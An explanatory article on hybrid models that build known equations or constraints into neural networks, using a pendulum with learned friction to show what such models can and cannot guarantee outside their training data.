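# Building Known Equations and Constraints into Neural Networks: What Is Guaranteed Outside the Training Data

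## A specified part, a learned part, and what counts as a guarantee

A hybrid model is a computer model with two parts. People specify one part exactly, as an equation, a conservation law, a symmetry or a set of logical rules. The other part, usually a neural network, is learned from data. Engineers and scientists build hybrid models for systems they understand only partly. Equations alone leave out whatever nobody has managed to describe. Networks alone need a lot of data and can "behave unpredictably outside their training distribution" (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). Combining the two is attractive because a correct law stays correct when conditions change. How much of that reliability carries over to the hybrid model depends on how its parts are combined and on exactly what its builders guarantee.

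The idea comes from process engineering in the early 1990s. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network‐first principles approach to process modeling*, modelled a fed-batch bioreactor, a tank of growing cells that operators feed as it runs. They had some of the governing equations and used a network to estimate several quantities that nobody could measure. They reported that the combination interpolated and extrapolated better than a network alone. Thompson and Kramer (1994), in *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks*, applied a similar scheme to penicillin fermentation. A simple process model "controls the extrapolation" where training data are missing, and the network compensates for that model's inaccuracy. According to the review by Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024), *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*, process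 engineers came to call these hybrid models, while control engineers used the slightly wider term grey-box models.

Interest grew again once software could train a network inside an equation solver. In *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2021) gave the approach a general form, a differential equation containing a trainable function. They placed it in a field now called scientific machine learning. In a blog post, *Scientific Machine Learning*, Rackauckas argued for hard-coding what science already knows so that the networks "just have to learn the leftovers".

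### A pendulum with unknown friction

A pendulum shows the arrangement in one line. The pull of gravity on it is textbook physics, while friction in the air and at the pivot is messier. Write θ for the angle from the vertical and v for the angular speed. The model is

θ″ = −ω₀² sin θ + g(θ, v)

The left side is the angular acceleration. The first term on the right is gravity, the *specified component*, with a constant ω₀ that sets the frequency of small swings. The second term, g, is a neural network, the *learned correction*. It is meant to match the *discrepancy*, the difference between the pendulum's true acceleration and what the gravity term alone predicts. To produce a forecast, a solver starts from a known angle and speed, computes the acceleration, updates the angle and speed over a small time step, and repeats.

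A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Here it takes in θ and v, forms weighted sums of them, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over a few layers to produce one number. With enough weights, such a formula can approximate practically any function, so it suits a term whose form is unknown. The networks in hybrid models are often tiny. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (Loman and Baker, 2025) uses at most 12 hidden units, which are the intermediate values inside the network.

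Training means choosing the weights. Someone films the pendulum and notes its angle at a series of times. The solver runs the model from the same starting point, and a loss function adds up the differences between the predicted and recorded angles. An optimisation routine calculates which direction to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats the process, typically many thousands of times. The procedure uses no information about swings that were not filmed.

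Adding a learned part to a known equation works well on data similar to the training data. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, tested this on a simulated pendulum with friction. They scored forecasts by the logarithm of the mean squared error, so lower is better. The frictionless equation alone scored −0.14, and a network alone scored −2.84. The hybrid of the two scored −7.86, close to the −8.28 of the complete equation with its constants fitted to the data. The hybrid also recovered the pendulum's period to within 4%. Fitting the frictionless equation alone gave an error of 13%, because the fit distorted its one constant to make up for the missing friction.

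The *training range* is the region of inputs that the data covers. If the film shows only gentle swings, the training range is a small patch of angles and speeds around rest, and forecasting a violent swing is *extrapolation*. *Out of distribution* (OOD) is a broader term. *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation* (Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues, 2022) applies it to any test whose distribution differs from that of the training data, even if only the proportion of slow and fast swings has changed. Inputs outside the training range are harder, because the data alone cannot determine what a network does there.

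Wehenkel and colleagues built such a case from videos of a real double pendulum, one arm hanging from another. They trained on the last 16 seconds of each 40-second run, after friction had slowed the arms, and tested on the first 12 seconds, when the arms moved faster. They also ran simulations, including one of an ordinary pendulum with friction. In that simulation, existing hybrid methods did very well under familiar conditions but poorly under shifted ones, even though their equation was still valid. So a correct equation in a model is not enough reason to trust the model under all conditions.

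### Four ways to join the parts

The pendulum equation above is an example of *an equation plus a learned correction*. The specified part could run by itself, and the network adds what that part leaves out.

A *projection* acts on the network's output. The network can produce any value, and a final projection layer replaces it with an allowed one, usually the nearest. Suppose friction may never speed the pendulum up. If the network outputs a friction force in the direction of motion, the nearest allowed value is zero, so the layer returns zero.

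*Structure built into the architecture* enforces the same rule by using a formula for g that satisfies it whatever the trained weights are. For example, let N(θ, v) be an ordinary network and set g = −v·N². Because N² is never negative, g either opposes the motion or is zero.

In the last design, *a learned network feeds an exact component*. For example, a network might estimate ω₀ and a friction coefficient from the first second of a video, and an exact equation would then use them to compute the rest of the swing. The 1992 bioreactor model used this design, as do many systems in which a network recognises objects and a logical program reasons about them. The exact component does its own step perfectly, but errors in the network's output can still make the result wrong.

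A single model can use several of these designs at once.

### Hard and soft constraints

A *hard constraint*, such as the formula −v·N², is a condition that every output satisfies because of how the model is built. A *soft constraint* is applied only during training. The builder adds a penalty to the cost function whenever the network breaks the rule at a sampled point, and hopes the trained network will follow the rule. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between enforcing compliance and encouraging it.

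Physical equations can enter as soft or hard constraints. In a physics-informed neural network, the network outputs the whole trajectory, and a penalty measures how far that trajectory deviates from the governing equation. Loman and Baker count this as a soft constraint. They count universal differential equations as hard constraints because a solver always integrates the equation itself, which includes the network as one term.

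In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) compared training with a penalty to building the constraint into the network. They fitted a function of one variable that should never decrease, using 100 noisy observations, and checked the slope at 10,000 points. Over 100 repetitions, training with a penalty gave a function free of violations only twice. A network that is monotone by construction had no violations in any run, and it fitted the data slightly better. On average, the penalised networks violated the constraint at only 0.6% of the points, and by tiny amounts, but these violations occurred inside the training interval. Once a network satisfies the constraint at a point, the penalty there drops to zero, so later training steps can cause it to violate the constraint again. The penalty has even less effect outside the training data, and Goertzen,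 Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, identify such inputs as the ones where penalties are least able to ensure compliance.

Wiedemann and colleagues also propose an improved soft method, which scored 100 out of 100 as well. That is a good result, but it rests on a check of 10,000 points. For the monotone architecture, a short proof establishes monotonicity at every point, regardless of how training turns out.

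### The three parts of a guarantee

A *guarantee* is a statement that a named property holds for every input in a named domain, provided that named assumptions are true. Unless the property, domain and assumptions are all named, nobody can tell what would violate the guarantee.

For the pendulum with g = −v·N², the property is that the swing never gains energy. Up to a constant factor, the energy is E = ½v² − ω₀² cos θ. Its rate of change is v·θ″ + ω₀² v sin θ, and substituting the model's equation leaves v·g = −v²N², which is never positive. The domain is every angle and every speed. The assumption is that the solver follows the equation closely. A crude solver with long time steps can add energy to the swing even where the equation removes it.

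Published guarantees differ mainly in which of the three parts is restrictive. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, prove that their networks meet constraints for all inputs, the widest possible domain, but the property is restricted to affine constraints, meaning linear equalities and inequalities on the output. HardNet++ handles curved constraints as well, by repeatedly adjusting the output until the violation is as small as desired, but its convergence theorem needs more assumptions: some output must satisfy all the constraints, the constraints must vary smoothly enough, and the violation must never flatten out into a place where the adjustments stall.

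A shield is a filter that checks an agent's actions against formal rules. Marra and colleagues identify assumptions about perception and the environment as its weak point. For example, a rule about pedestrians does not protect a pedestrian the camera fails to detect.

The domain can also be wide in one input and narrow in another. Schweidtmann and colleagues give an example with three inputs:

y = x₃/(x₃ + p) · f(x₁, x₂)

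Here f is a network and the fraction is a known law with one constant p. The model can extrapolate in x₃ far beyond any tested value, as long as that law still governs the system, but in x₁ and x₂ it relies only on the data. A claim that this model extrapolates is therefore incomplete without a direction.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Most of the trouble with guarantees lies in the property. People describe a model as safe, stable, physically consistent or reliable, and they may mean any of the following:

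1. *Bounded output*: the model's output never exceeds a fixed size.
2. *Satisfied constraint*: the output obeys a stated rule, such as "friction never adds energy".
3. *Closeness to the specified equation*: the output stays within a fixed distance of what the specified component alone would give.
4. *Closeness to the truth*: the output stays within a fixed distance of what the real system does.

A pendulum model can have the first three everywhere and still lack closeness to the truth. Choose the correction

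g(θ, v) = −0.3 tanh(v·N(θ, v)²)

where tanh is a curve that squeezes any number into the interval from −1 to 1 and keeps its sign. Whatever the weights, g never exceeds 0.3 in size, so the model never strays further than 0.3 from the gravity equation. The acceleration therefore never exceeds ω₀² + 0.3, which bounds the output. And g never points along the motion, so the energy never grows.

*Data Driven Modeling of a Magnetic Newton's Cradle* (Koumoutsakos and Litvinov, 2026) describes the drag on its pendulums with two terms, one proportional to the speed and one proportional to its square. Suppose, with invented coefficients, that the true friction at speed v has size 0.1v + 0.1v², and that the training data contains speeds up to 1 radian per second. Friction in that range is at most 0.2, which is below the model's cap of 0.3, so the network can fit the data perfectly. At 5 radians per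 second the true friction is 3.0, but the model can supply at most 0.3, so it is wrong by at least 2.7. For a pendulum that swings 1.45 times a second, as the paper's do, peak speeds of 1 and 5 radians per second correspond to swings of about 6 and 32 degrees. The forecast for the larger swing is bad even though all three guarantees still hold.

In general, if the discrepancy is d and the cap is c, the model's error is g − d. Since g is at most c in size, the size of the error lies between |d| − c and |d| + c. A cap therefore keeps a model near the truth only where the discrepancy is small. Whether it is small at high speed depends on the pendulum, so no property of the network can guarantee it. Removing the cap would not help much. The network could then produce the right friction at 5 radians per second, but data from slow swings would not train it to do so.

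Real friction is more complicated than a two-term model. *Nonlinear Damping of the 'Linear' Pendulum* reports measurements of a pendulum left to run down. In a typical record, one kind of friction dominated early, another in the middle, and dry friction in the bearings at the end. A network trained only on the middle of such a record would have data in which just one of the three dominated.

Adding more constraints helps less than one might expect. In *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) formalize this by considering the set of all candidate laws of motion that pass a given list of physical checks. The set contains the true law, and each further valid check can only make the set smaller. But the worst remaining candidate may still be far from the true law unless the checks determine the law completely.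 If the only check on the pendulum is that friction never adds energy, the set includes laws with no friction, the correct friction, and friction a thousand times too strong.

A network can also fit the data accurately and still violate a known constraint. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) reports that, in a test on a chemical distillation process, an ordinary network had a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ but violated a known constraint by 0.24. Adding a light penalty for violations raised the error to 2.4 × 10⁻³ and reduced the violation only to about 0.21.

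"Physically consistent" is the phrase that most often obscures the differences between these properties. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of models that predict how machines and batteries wear out, finds that papers often claim physical consistency but share no definition of it. Some mean that the model obeys conservation laws, others that wear never reverses, or only that a battery's charge stays between 0 and 1. The review also warns that enforcing part of the physics can make a model look consistent just when the omitted physics becomes dominant, as with the capped pendulum at 5 radians per second.

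## What a network without built-in structure does beyond its data

A pendulum correction g trained only on slow swings still returns a number for fast ones. For the most common kind of network, we can roughly predict that number.

### A patchwork of straight pieces

The usual nonlinear function inside a network is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner. Adding and stacking these functions only produces more straight pieces, so the graph of a ReLU network is a chain of line segments when there is one input and a set of connected flat pieces when there are several.

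Inside the training range, straight pieces approximate a smooth curve well. A piece of width h that joins two points on a curve f misses the curve by at most h² max|f″|/8, where the second derivative f″ measures how sharply the curve bends. For f(x) = x², f″ is 2 everywhere, so a piece of width 1 misses by at most 0.25 and a piece of width 0.1 by at most 0.0025. Shifting each piece to split its error evenly above and below the curve halves these figures, which is the best that pieces of equal width can do. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, found that trained networks missed by 1.3 to 14.9 times this minimum. They also fitted x² with a network of fixed size while raising the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052 while the number of corners in use rose only from 10 to 12, so the extra data mostly improved where the corners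 were placed.

Beyond the last training point there is no data to place another corner, so the outermost piece continues forever. A ReLU network fitted to x² between −3 and 3 has a slope of about 6 at x = 3 and continues as roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 30 it gives 171 instead of 900. The same happens with the pendulum with true friction 0.1v + 0.1v² and training speeds up to 1 radian per second. Without a cap, a ReLU correction that fits the data perfectly has a slope of 0.3 at the edge of the training range. At 5 radians per second it gives 1.4, less than half the true 3.0.

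A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its output eventually becomes straight along any direction. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved how quickly this happens for an idealised two-layer ReLU network, which is infinitely wide and trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Along any direction from the origin, the network's slope approaches a constant, and its deviation from that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. Ordinary finite networks behaved the same way in their experiments. Straight lines fitted to the predictions just outside the data always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means exactly straight.

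Continuing in a straight line is correct if the target is itself straight. Xu and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the idealised network learns a linear target everywhere, provided the data covers every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, or restricted some inputs to negative values, the errors outside the data were much larger. A ReLU network can also extrapolate |x| correctly, since it is two straight lines meeting at a corner, as long as that corner lies inside the training range. But if the data covers only three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth, it contains no information about the other forty-seven. Rocha and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is correct only if the network can represent the target exactly and the data determines which of the network's possible functions is the right one.

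Networks built from tanh or the similar sigmoid curve level off outside the training data. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) shows that those with one input approach a constant exponentially fast outside the training interval. Rocha and colleagues trained a network on x² using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. Although a single GELU unit is flat on one side, the network grew on both sides, but only linearly. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000.

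Dakhmouche and Gorji trace such failures to a lack of what they call structural variability. A network repeats one kind of building block many times, whereas the formulas of physics use several kinds. They classify a function by the order and algebraic form of the differential equation it satisfies. Sine and cosine both satisfy y″ = −y, so they count as the same structure. They argue that if a model's building blocks do not span enough structures, some smooth function will fit the data and still lie arbitrarily far from every function the model can express. Their written proof covers only building blocks that all satisfy the same linear differential equation, which a tanh network's do not. As a remedy, they tried a network that combines subnetworks of different depths. This reduced the mean squared error outside the data from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine, but increased it from 0.0018 to 0.0076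 on a tanh curve, where levelling off was already the right behaviour.

### Bounded is not correct

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation step, anywhere in a network, bounds the output for every possible input. The step shifts and rescales the values in a layer so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the input grows tenfold, the values in the layer grow roughly tenfold too, and the rescaling cancels the growth. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the output grow without limit.

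This theorem also assumes an idealised network, infinitely wide and trained to convergence, and it bounds the output averaged over random starting weights. The bound depends on the training process, because the architecture alone sets no common limit on the output. Ziomek and colleagues show that, even with layer normalisation, some of the weights that fit the data equally well give arbitrarily large outputs.

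Layer normalisation does help in practice. Ziomek and colleagues trained ordinary finite networks to predict a structural property of proteins, using only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms, and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation accounted for 50% of the variation among the large proteins, against 31% for a network without it, although the two did about equally well on small proteins. But Ziomek and colleagues point out that a stable extrapolation need not be correct. In simpler tests, the normalised networks' predictions levelled off beyond the training data whether the data came from a sine, a parabola or a straight line, while the ordinary network continued the straight line correctly.

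Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found another predictable pattern in networks that take images or text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards a constant close to the best single answer possible without looking at the input. For a classifier, that answer is the overall frequency of each class; for a network trained on squared error, it is the average of the training targets. The pattern held across eight datasets and several architectures. They suggest that unfamiliar inputs match the patterns in the trained weights poorly, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the output consists mostly of the constants that each layer adds. Exceptions include adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Kang and colleagues say that they cannot yet characterise when the drift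 will occur and how far it will go.

The drift toward a constant output can be useful when a safe default exists. In one experiment, a network learned to predict the reward for each possible answer to an image: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Abstaining is the best policy if the answer must be the same for every image, and the network abstained more often as the images became noisier.

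A pendulum has no safe default value for the correction. Friction opposes the motion, so it averages about zero over many swings, and a correction that fell back on this average would remove friction where it is strongest. In any case, g has two inputs, an unbounded numerical output and no normalisation, and Rocha and colleagues expect networks of this type to diverge.

### Two laws that agree on the data

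Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that the obstacle to finding the right continuation is in the data, so every network and training method faces it.

Two processes are *observationally equivalent* to within ε on the training range, or window, if the root-mean-square difference between their outputs over the training inputs is at most ε. Outside the window, they may differ by any amount.

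Now suppose that one of two such processes produced n measurements, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and that some procedure has to decide which process it was. Proposition 1 of the paper states that, for whichever process the procedure identifies less reliably, its chance of being right is at most

Φ(√n ε / (2σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A coin toss corresponds to Φ(0) = 0.5. The formula comes from comparing signal with noise. Each measurement contains a difference of about ε under noise of size σ, and pooling n measurements makes the difference stand out √n times more clearly. The best possible test draws its line halfway between the two candidates, which is where the 2 comes from.

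The paper gives a case with n = 200, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.071. The quantity in brackets is then 1.004, and Φ is 0.842, so even the best procedure is wrong about one time in six. If the two processes were ten times closer, Φ would drop to 0.54.

For the pendulum, suppose the film shows only slow swings, with speeds spread evenly up to 0.1 radians per second. We want to tell the true friction law, 0.1v + 0.1v², from a simpler candidate, 0.1v. Over these speeds the two differ by a root-mean-square of 0.00045. With 200 friction measurements and noise of 0.01, no procedure can guarantee more than a 62% chance of choosing the correct law. At 5 radians per second, however, the true law gives a friction of 3.0 and the simpler one gives 0.5.

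The bound still applies when the model is chosen by how well it predicts held-back data, the usual safeguard in machine learning. The held-back points come from the same window, where both candidates predict nearly the same values, and any score on them is calculated from the same n measurements. This is also true of cross-validation, which repeats the test with different parts of the data held back. Collecting more data in the window helps only if the candidates differ there. If they are identical throughout the window and differ only beyond it, the limit stays at 50% for any n.

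Researchers have known for decades that learning needs some assumption. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method beats any other on unseen inputs when every possible labelling is equally likely. Assuming that the world is smooth removes that difficulty, but Aguilar and colleagues point out that the problem they describe remains, because both candidates can be perfectly smooth, as the two friction laws are.

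Data from just beyond the window helps to distinguish the candidates. If the difference between them grows at rate r past the edge, a strip of width √3 ε/r is wide enough for their root-mean-square difference there to reach ε. Aguilar and colleagues tested this with four candidate models of a sine, over 300 trials. Cross-validation inside the window chose the right model 81.3% of the time, and validation on a strip outside it chose the right one every time. The noise in this test was too low for Proposition 1 to impose any limit, so cross-validation's mistakes were a practical failing and not a consequence of the theorem. A strip can only separate candidates that differ within it, so those that first differ further out require data from there.

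### A sine and a polynomial

The paper's simplest experiment uses the function sin x. Close to zero, the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

is almost the same function. It is the ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of the sine. Between −π and π the two differ by a root-mean-square 0.0016, and between π and 3π by about 230.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to predict sin x from x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. Its average error, as a percentage of the target's average size, was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside. An identical network given the pair (sin x, cos x) as input instead of x had an error of 0.3% both inside and outside the range.

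The two features repeat every 2π, so they have the same values at x = 4 and x = 4 − 2π. Every test input therefore has the same features as some input in the training window, and the network never extrapolates. Choosing these features means assuming that the process repeats every 2π. If the true process had been the polynomial, the same predictions would have had an error of 99.8%. A method that fits a few polynomial terms recovered the polynomial perfectly when the data came from it, but when the data came from the sine, the method's error outside the window was above 9,999%.

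This data had no noise, so in principle it was enough to tell the two functions apart, and Proposition 1 does not apply. Ordinary training on raw x still did not find the right continuation.

Features that are nearly right help less than exact ones. On a harder set of periodic functions, features with a 10% error in frequency gave a test error of 0.258, compared with 0.008 for exact features and 0.554 for none. Inside the training window, the slightly wrong features had a lower error than the exact ones, 0.004 against 0.008, so the fit to the data did not reveal that the frequency was wrong. When four inputs interacted, supplying the right features for only some of them was worse than supplying none.

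### Tests on scientific data

Kepler's third law gives a planet's orbital period from its distance to the star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues used data on 1,881 known planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance to predict the periods of 481 planets further out. A network trained on the raw numbers had an error of 6.9% on the near planets and 79.0% on the far ones. A straight-line fit to the logarithms, which are linearly related under Kepler's law, had an error of 3.8% on the far planets. Its fitted exponents were 1.493 and −0.493, compared with 1.5 and −0.5 in the law.

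A network trained on the same logarithms still had an error of 60.9% because it did not continue the straight line beyond the training range. In the sine experiment, the features mapped every test input into the training range, but logarithms only reduce the distance to it. The assumption therefore has to cover the type of model as well as its inputs.

The other tests used less tidy data. In one, an image classifier learned to detect tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and was then tested on slides from a fourth, which stained them differently. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random tumour image above a random healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.998 at the first three hospitals and 0.754 at the new one. Converting all the slides to a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, raised the score at the new hospital to 0.984. A cruder adjustment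 of each image's colours did just as well, which suggests that the improvement came from removing the colour difference and not from the particular physics.

A classifier trained on yeast DNA to recognise protein-coding stretches was tested on five other organisms. With standard inputs, it scored 0.459 on the tuberculosis bacterium, slightly worse than guessing. With features taken from the genetic code, such as the pattern that repeats every three letters in coding DNA, it scored 0.750 on that bacterium and up to 0.960 on the others.

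In all these cases, the right continuation came from something people knew about the process. A model that continues a straight line or settles on an average also relies on an assumption, but nobody chose it. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026), a study of physical systems that change phase, likewise reports that a model's built-in tendencies, rather than how well it fits the training data, govern its extrapolation. Equation-learning networks and symmetric architectures build the chosen assumption into the network's design, while a hybrid model includes it as an equation.

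### Simplicity as the assumption

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, give evidence that nobody needs to supply the assumption, because a general preference for simple explanations is enough. They trained an image generator on circles with four of the eight possible combinations of size, colour and background, and it drew the other four correctly. In a simplified version of the task, they deliberately trained some networks to get the missing combinations wrong. Those networks had consistently larger weights than the one that generalised, so the correct solution was also the simplest by that measure.

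They also proved that a method which penalises complexity will find the true model, with an error that shrinks as 1/n in the best case. The theorem assumes that the true model is the simplest, by a measure of simplicity chosen beforehand, that fits the data.

The assumption that the simplest function is the right one is often reasonable, but it can be false, and it depends on how simplicity is measured. Dakhmouche and Gorji prefer functions with simpler differential equations. By that measure the sine is simpler than its Taylor polynomial, since it satisfies y″ = −y, while the simplest comparable equation for the polynomial sets its tenth derivative to zero. Counting powers of x instead makes the polynomial simpler, because it has five terms and the sine has infinitely many. For the very slow pendulum, almost any measure would favour friction of 0.1v over the correct 0.1v + 0.1v², which gives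 a value too low by 2.5 at 5 radians per second.

A strong enough smoothness assumption can justify extrapolation over a definite distance. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, study holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that they extend to complex numbers. Many equations in physics and engineering have solutions of this kind. For suitable families of polynomials and networks, they prove that the error shrinks as data accumulates, even in a region larger than the training range, with the size of that region depending on how smooth the target is. They also assume a fixed limit on the functions' size, which rules out pairs that agree closely on the data and then diverge widely outside it. Relying on the guarantee requires knowing that the target meets these assumptions.

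### Pretraining as the assumption

Pretraining on many other problems could also supply the missing knowledge. Aguilar and colleagues tested two pretrained models without changing their weights: TabPFN, which predicts values in tables, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. On the sine test, TabPFN's error was 226.2% with raw inputs and 0.1% with sine and cosine columns added to the table. TimesFM's error was 8.9% with raw inputs and 1.0% with the extra features.

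TimesFM's good result came from an assumption it had acquired in pretraining. When the data came from the Taylor polynomial, it still forecast a sine, with an error of 99.8%. TabPFN's predictions tend instead to stay within the range of the examples it is given. *From Tables to Time* (2025), which adapts the model's second version to forecasting, explains that its training problems were random splits of the same dataset, so the answers usually lay within that range.

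Newer versions of TabPFN extrapolate better. In *TabularMath* (2026), a benchmark that includes tables built from school mathematics problems, TabPFN v2.5 was the only one of nine tabular methods whose predictions typically followed the targets beyond the training range, with a median R² of 0.76. It still got only 7.8% of those answers right, and it got none right in 70 of the 100 problem families.

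Even training on a lot of data from the process itself does not guarantee that a network learns the underlying law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately. After further training to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a law of gravitation that made no physical sense and differed between portions of the data. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the failure persisted with as many as 20 billion tokens of training data. The transformer was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so the result is little evidence of what much larger models learn. It does show that even many accurate predictions are not evidence that a model has found the law behind them.

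## A known equation plus a learned correction

The pendulum model with gravity and a network for friction follows a general recipe. Let x stand for the state of a system, meaning all the numbers that determine what it does next. The model is

dx/dt = f_phy(x) + f_aug(x)

where f_phy is the specified equation and f_aug, short for augmentation, is the learned correction. For the pendulum, the state is the pair (θ, v). The equation supplies (v, −ω₀² sin θ) and the network supplies (0, g(θ, v)).

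### Training through a solver

An equation usually contains a few unknown constants, such as ω₀, and training adjusts them together with the network's weights. The simplest solver, Euler's method, computes each new state as the old one plus the time step multiplied by (f_phy + f_aug).

The hard part is calculating how a slight change in each constant or weight would affect the loss. Such a change alters the first step, which moves the starting point of the next step, and so on to the end of the trajectory. Adjoint methods calculate all these derivatives at once by solving a companion equation backwards in time. Some save memory by also recomputing the trajectory backwards. Rackauckas and colleagues warn that this recomputation can become unstable for stiff equations, in which some quantities change much faster than others, so their software also offers methods that store parts of the original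 trajectory.

To save computation, one can skip the solver, estimate dx/dt from neighbouring measurements, and fit f_phy + f_aug to the estimates by ordinary regression. But this requires measurements of every component of the state, and it magnifies noise. If each angle reading can be off by 0.01 radians and the readings are 0.06 seconds apart, the estimated speed can be off by 0.02/0.06, or about 0.33 radians per second. Yin and colleagues found that training through the solver gave better forecasts and more stable behaviour.

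In a universal differential equation, the general form that Rackauckas and colleagues introduced, the trainable function can sit anywhere in the equation. Their leading example is additive. It describes a population of prey x and predators y:

dx/dt = αx + U₁(x, y)
dy/dt = −δy + U₂(x, y)

The prey breed at a known rate α, the predators die off at a rate δ, and the networks U₁ and U₂ stand for the unknown effects of hunting. In the Lotka–Volterra equations that generated the data, those effects are −βxy and γxy.

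After training the networks, Rackauckas and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a network's output. The search recovered the two xy terms, and the resulting equations, rather than the networks, produced the paper's accurate forecast far beyond the training data. In another example, a fluid whose stress depends on its history, they kept the networks, which were more than 50 times as accurate as a linear approximation. However, they tested these networks at an oscillation frequency of 1.5, inside the training range of 1 to 2.

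### Many splits fit the same data

The loss depends only on the sum f_phy + f_aug, so it cannot determine how much each part should contribute. Huang (2026), in *SJEPA*, puts this as a one-line identity. If r is any function that both parts can absorb, then

f_phy + f_aug = (f_phy + r) + (f_aug − r)

At the extreme, the equation contributes nothing and the network reproduces everything. Persson, Fabrini and colleagues (2026) warn in *Curriculum Multiple Shooting for Robust Training of Neural and Universal Differential Equations* that the network can "cannibalise" the mechanistic part in this way.

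The split makes no difference to predictions on the training data, but it can matter a great deal outside that data. Suppose that ω₀² is 1 and that the recorded swings stay within 0.5 radians (29 degrees). A model with the correct gravity term, −sin θ, fits the data. So does a model whose equation has only −0.5 sin θ and whose network has learned the other half. When the pendulum is held at 2.5 radians (143 degrees), the true acceleration from gravity is −0.60, and the model with the full gravity term still returns this value. In the other model, the equation returns −0.30, but a ReLU network that continues in a straight line from 0.5 radians returns −1.12, so the total is −1.42, more than twice the true value.

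### The smallest correction

Yin and colleagues proposed a method, APHYNITY, that chooses the equation and correction that together reproduce the data with the smallest possible correction. They measure the correction's size by summing |f_aug(x)|² over the training states. The network is therefore used only for what the equation cannot fit.

To see what the rule does, write F for the true rate of change. A pair that reproduces the data exactly must have f_aug = F − f_phy at every training state. Making the correction as small as possible therefore means choosing f_phy to minimise

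Σ |F(x) − f_phy(x)|²

which is an ordinary least-squares fit of the equation to the true rates of change.

Suppose further that the equation is a weighted sum of fixed terms, w₁φ₁ + … + w_Mφ_M, with only the coefficients unknown. These sums form a linear space, like a plane through the origin. At the minimum, a small change in any coefficient makes no difference to the total, so the derivative with respect to each w_j is zero:

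Σ φ_j(x) · (F(x) − f_phy(x)) = 0

Functions whose products add up to zero in this way are orthogonal on the training states. The correction is then orthogonal to every term of the equation, so f_phy is the projection of F onto the plane, the point where a perpendicular from F meets it. There is only one such point, so the rule gives a unique split. Yin and colleagues prove more generally that the split is unique whenever every function has exactly one nearest member in the family of equations. With this measure of size, every closed convex family meets that condition.

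Networks rarely reproduce data exactly, so in practice training balances the two aims. A simple version minimises

|F − f_phy − f_aug|² + λ|f_aug|²

Let r = F − f_phy be the discrepancy at a given state. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to f_aug to zero gives f_aug = r/(1 + λ), and substituting this back gives a loss of λr²/(1 + λ). This is a constant multiple of r², so the best f_phy is still the projection. But the correction is too small by a factor of 1 + λ, which leaves an error of λr/(1 + λ). Yin and colleagues reduce this error by steadily raising the weight on fitting the data until the misfit is negligible.

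The smallest-correction rule helped recover physical constants in simulations. In one simulation, two substances diffused and reacted, but the equation given to the model covered only the diffusion. Fitting that equation alone gave diffusion constants that were off by 67.6%. Adding a network without the rule reduced the error to 6.4%, and adding one with the rule reduced it to 2.3%. The size of the correction also indicated how much the equation left out. For the pendulum, it was 132 with the frictionless equation and 8.5 when the equation included friction.

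### A unique split can still be wrong

A unique answer need not be the true one. Suppose someone models gravity with the textbook approximation for small swings, −kθ, when the truth is −sin θ. The correct value of k is 1, because sin θ is almost equal to θ near zero. If the training angles are spread evenly between −1 and 1 radian, the least-squares value is

k = ∫θ sin θ dθ / ∫θ² dθ = 0.904

So the smallest-correction rule makes k about 10% too low even with perfect data. With angles up to 2 radians, it gives k = 0.65, which means the fitted constant depends on how far the pendulum swung. The rule amounts to assuming that the equation is as nearly right as the data allow. That assumption is false here because the true discrepancy, θ − sin θ, is larger than the smallest one that fits.

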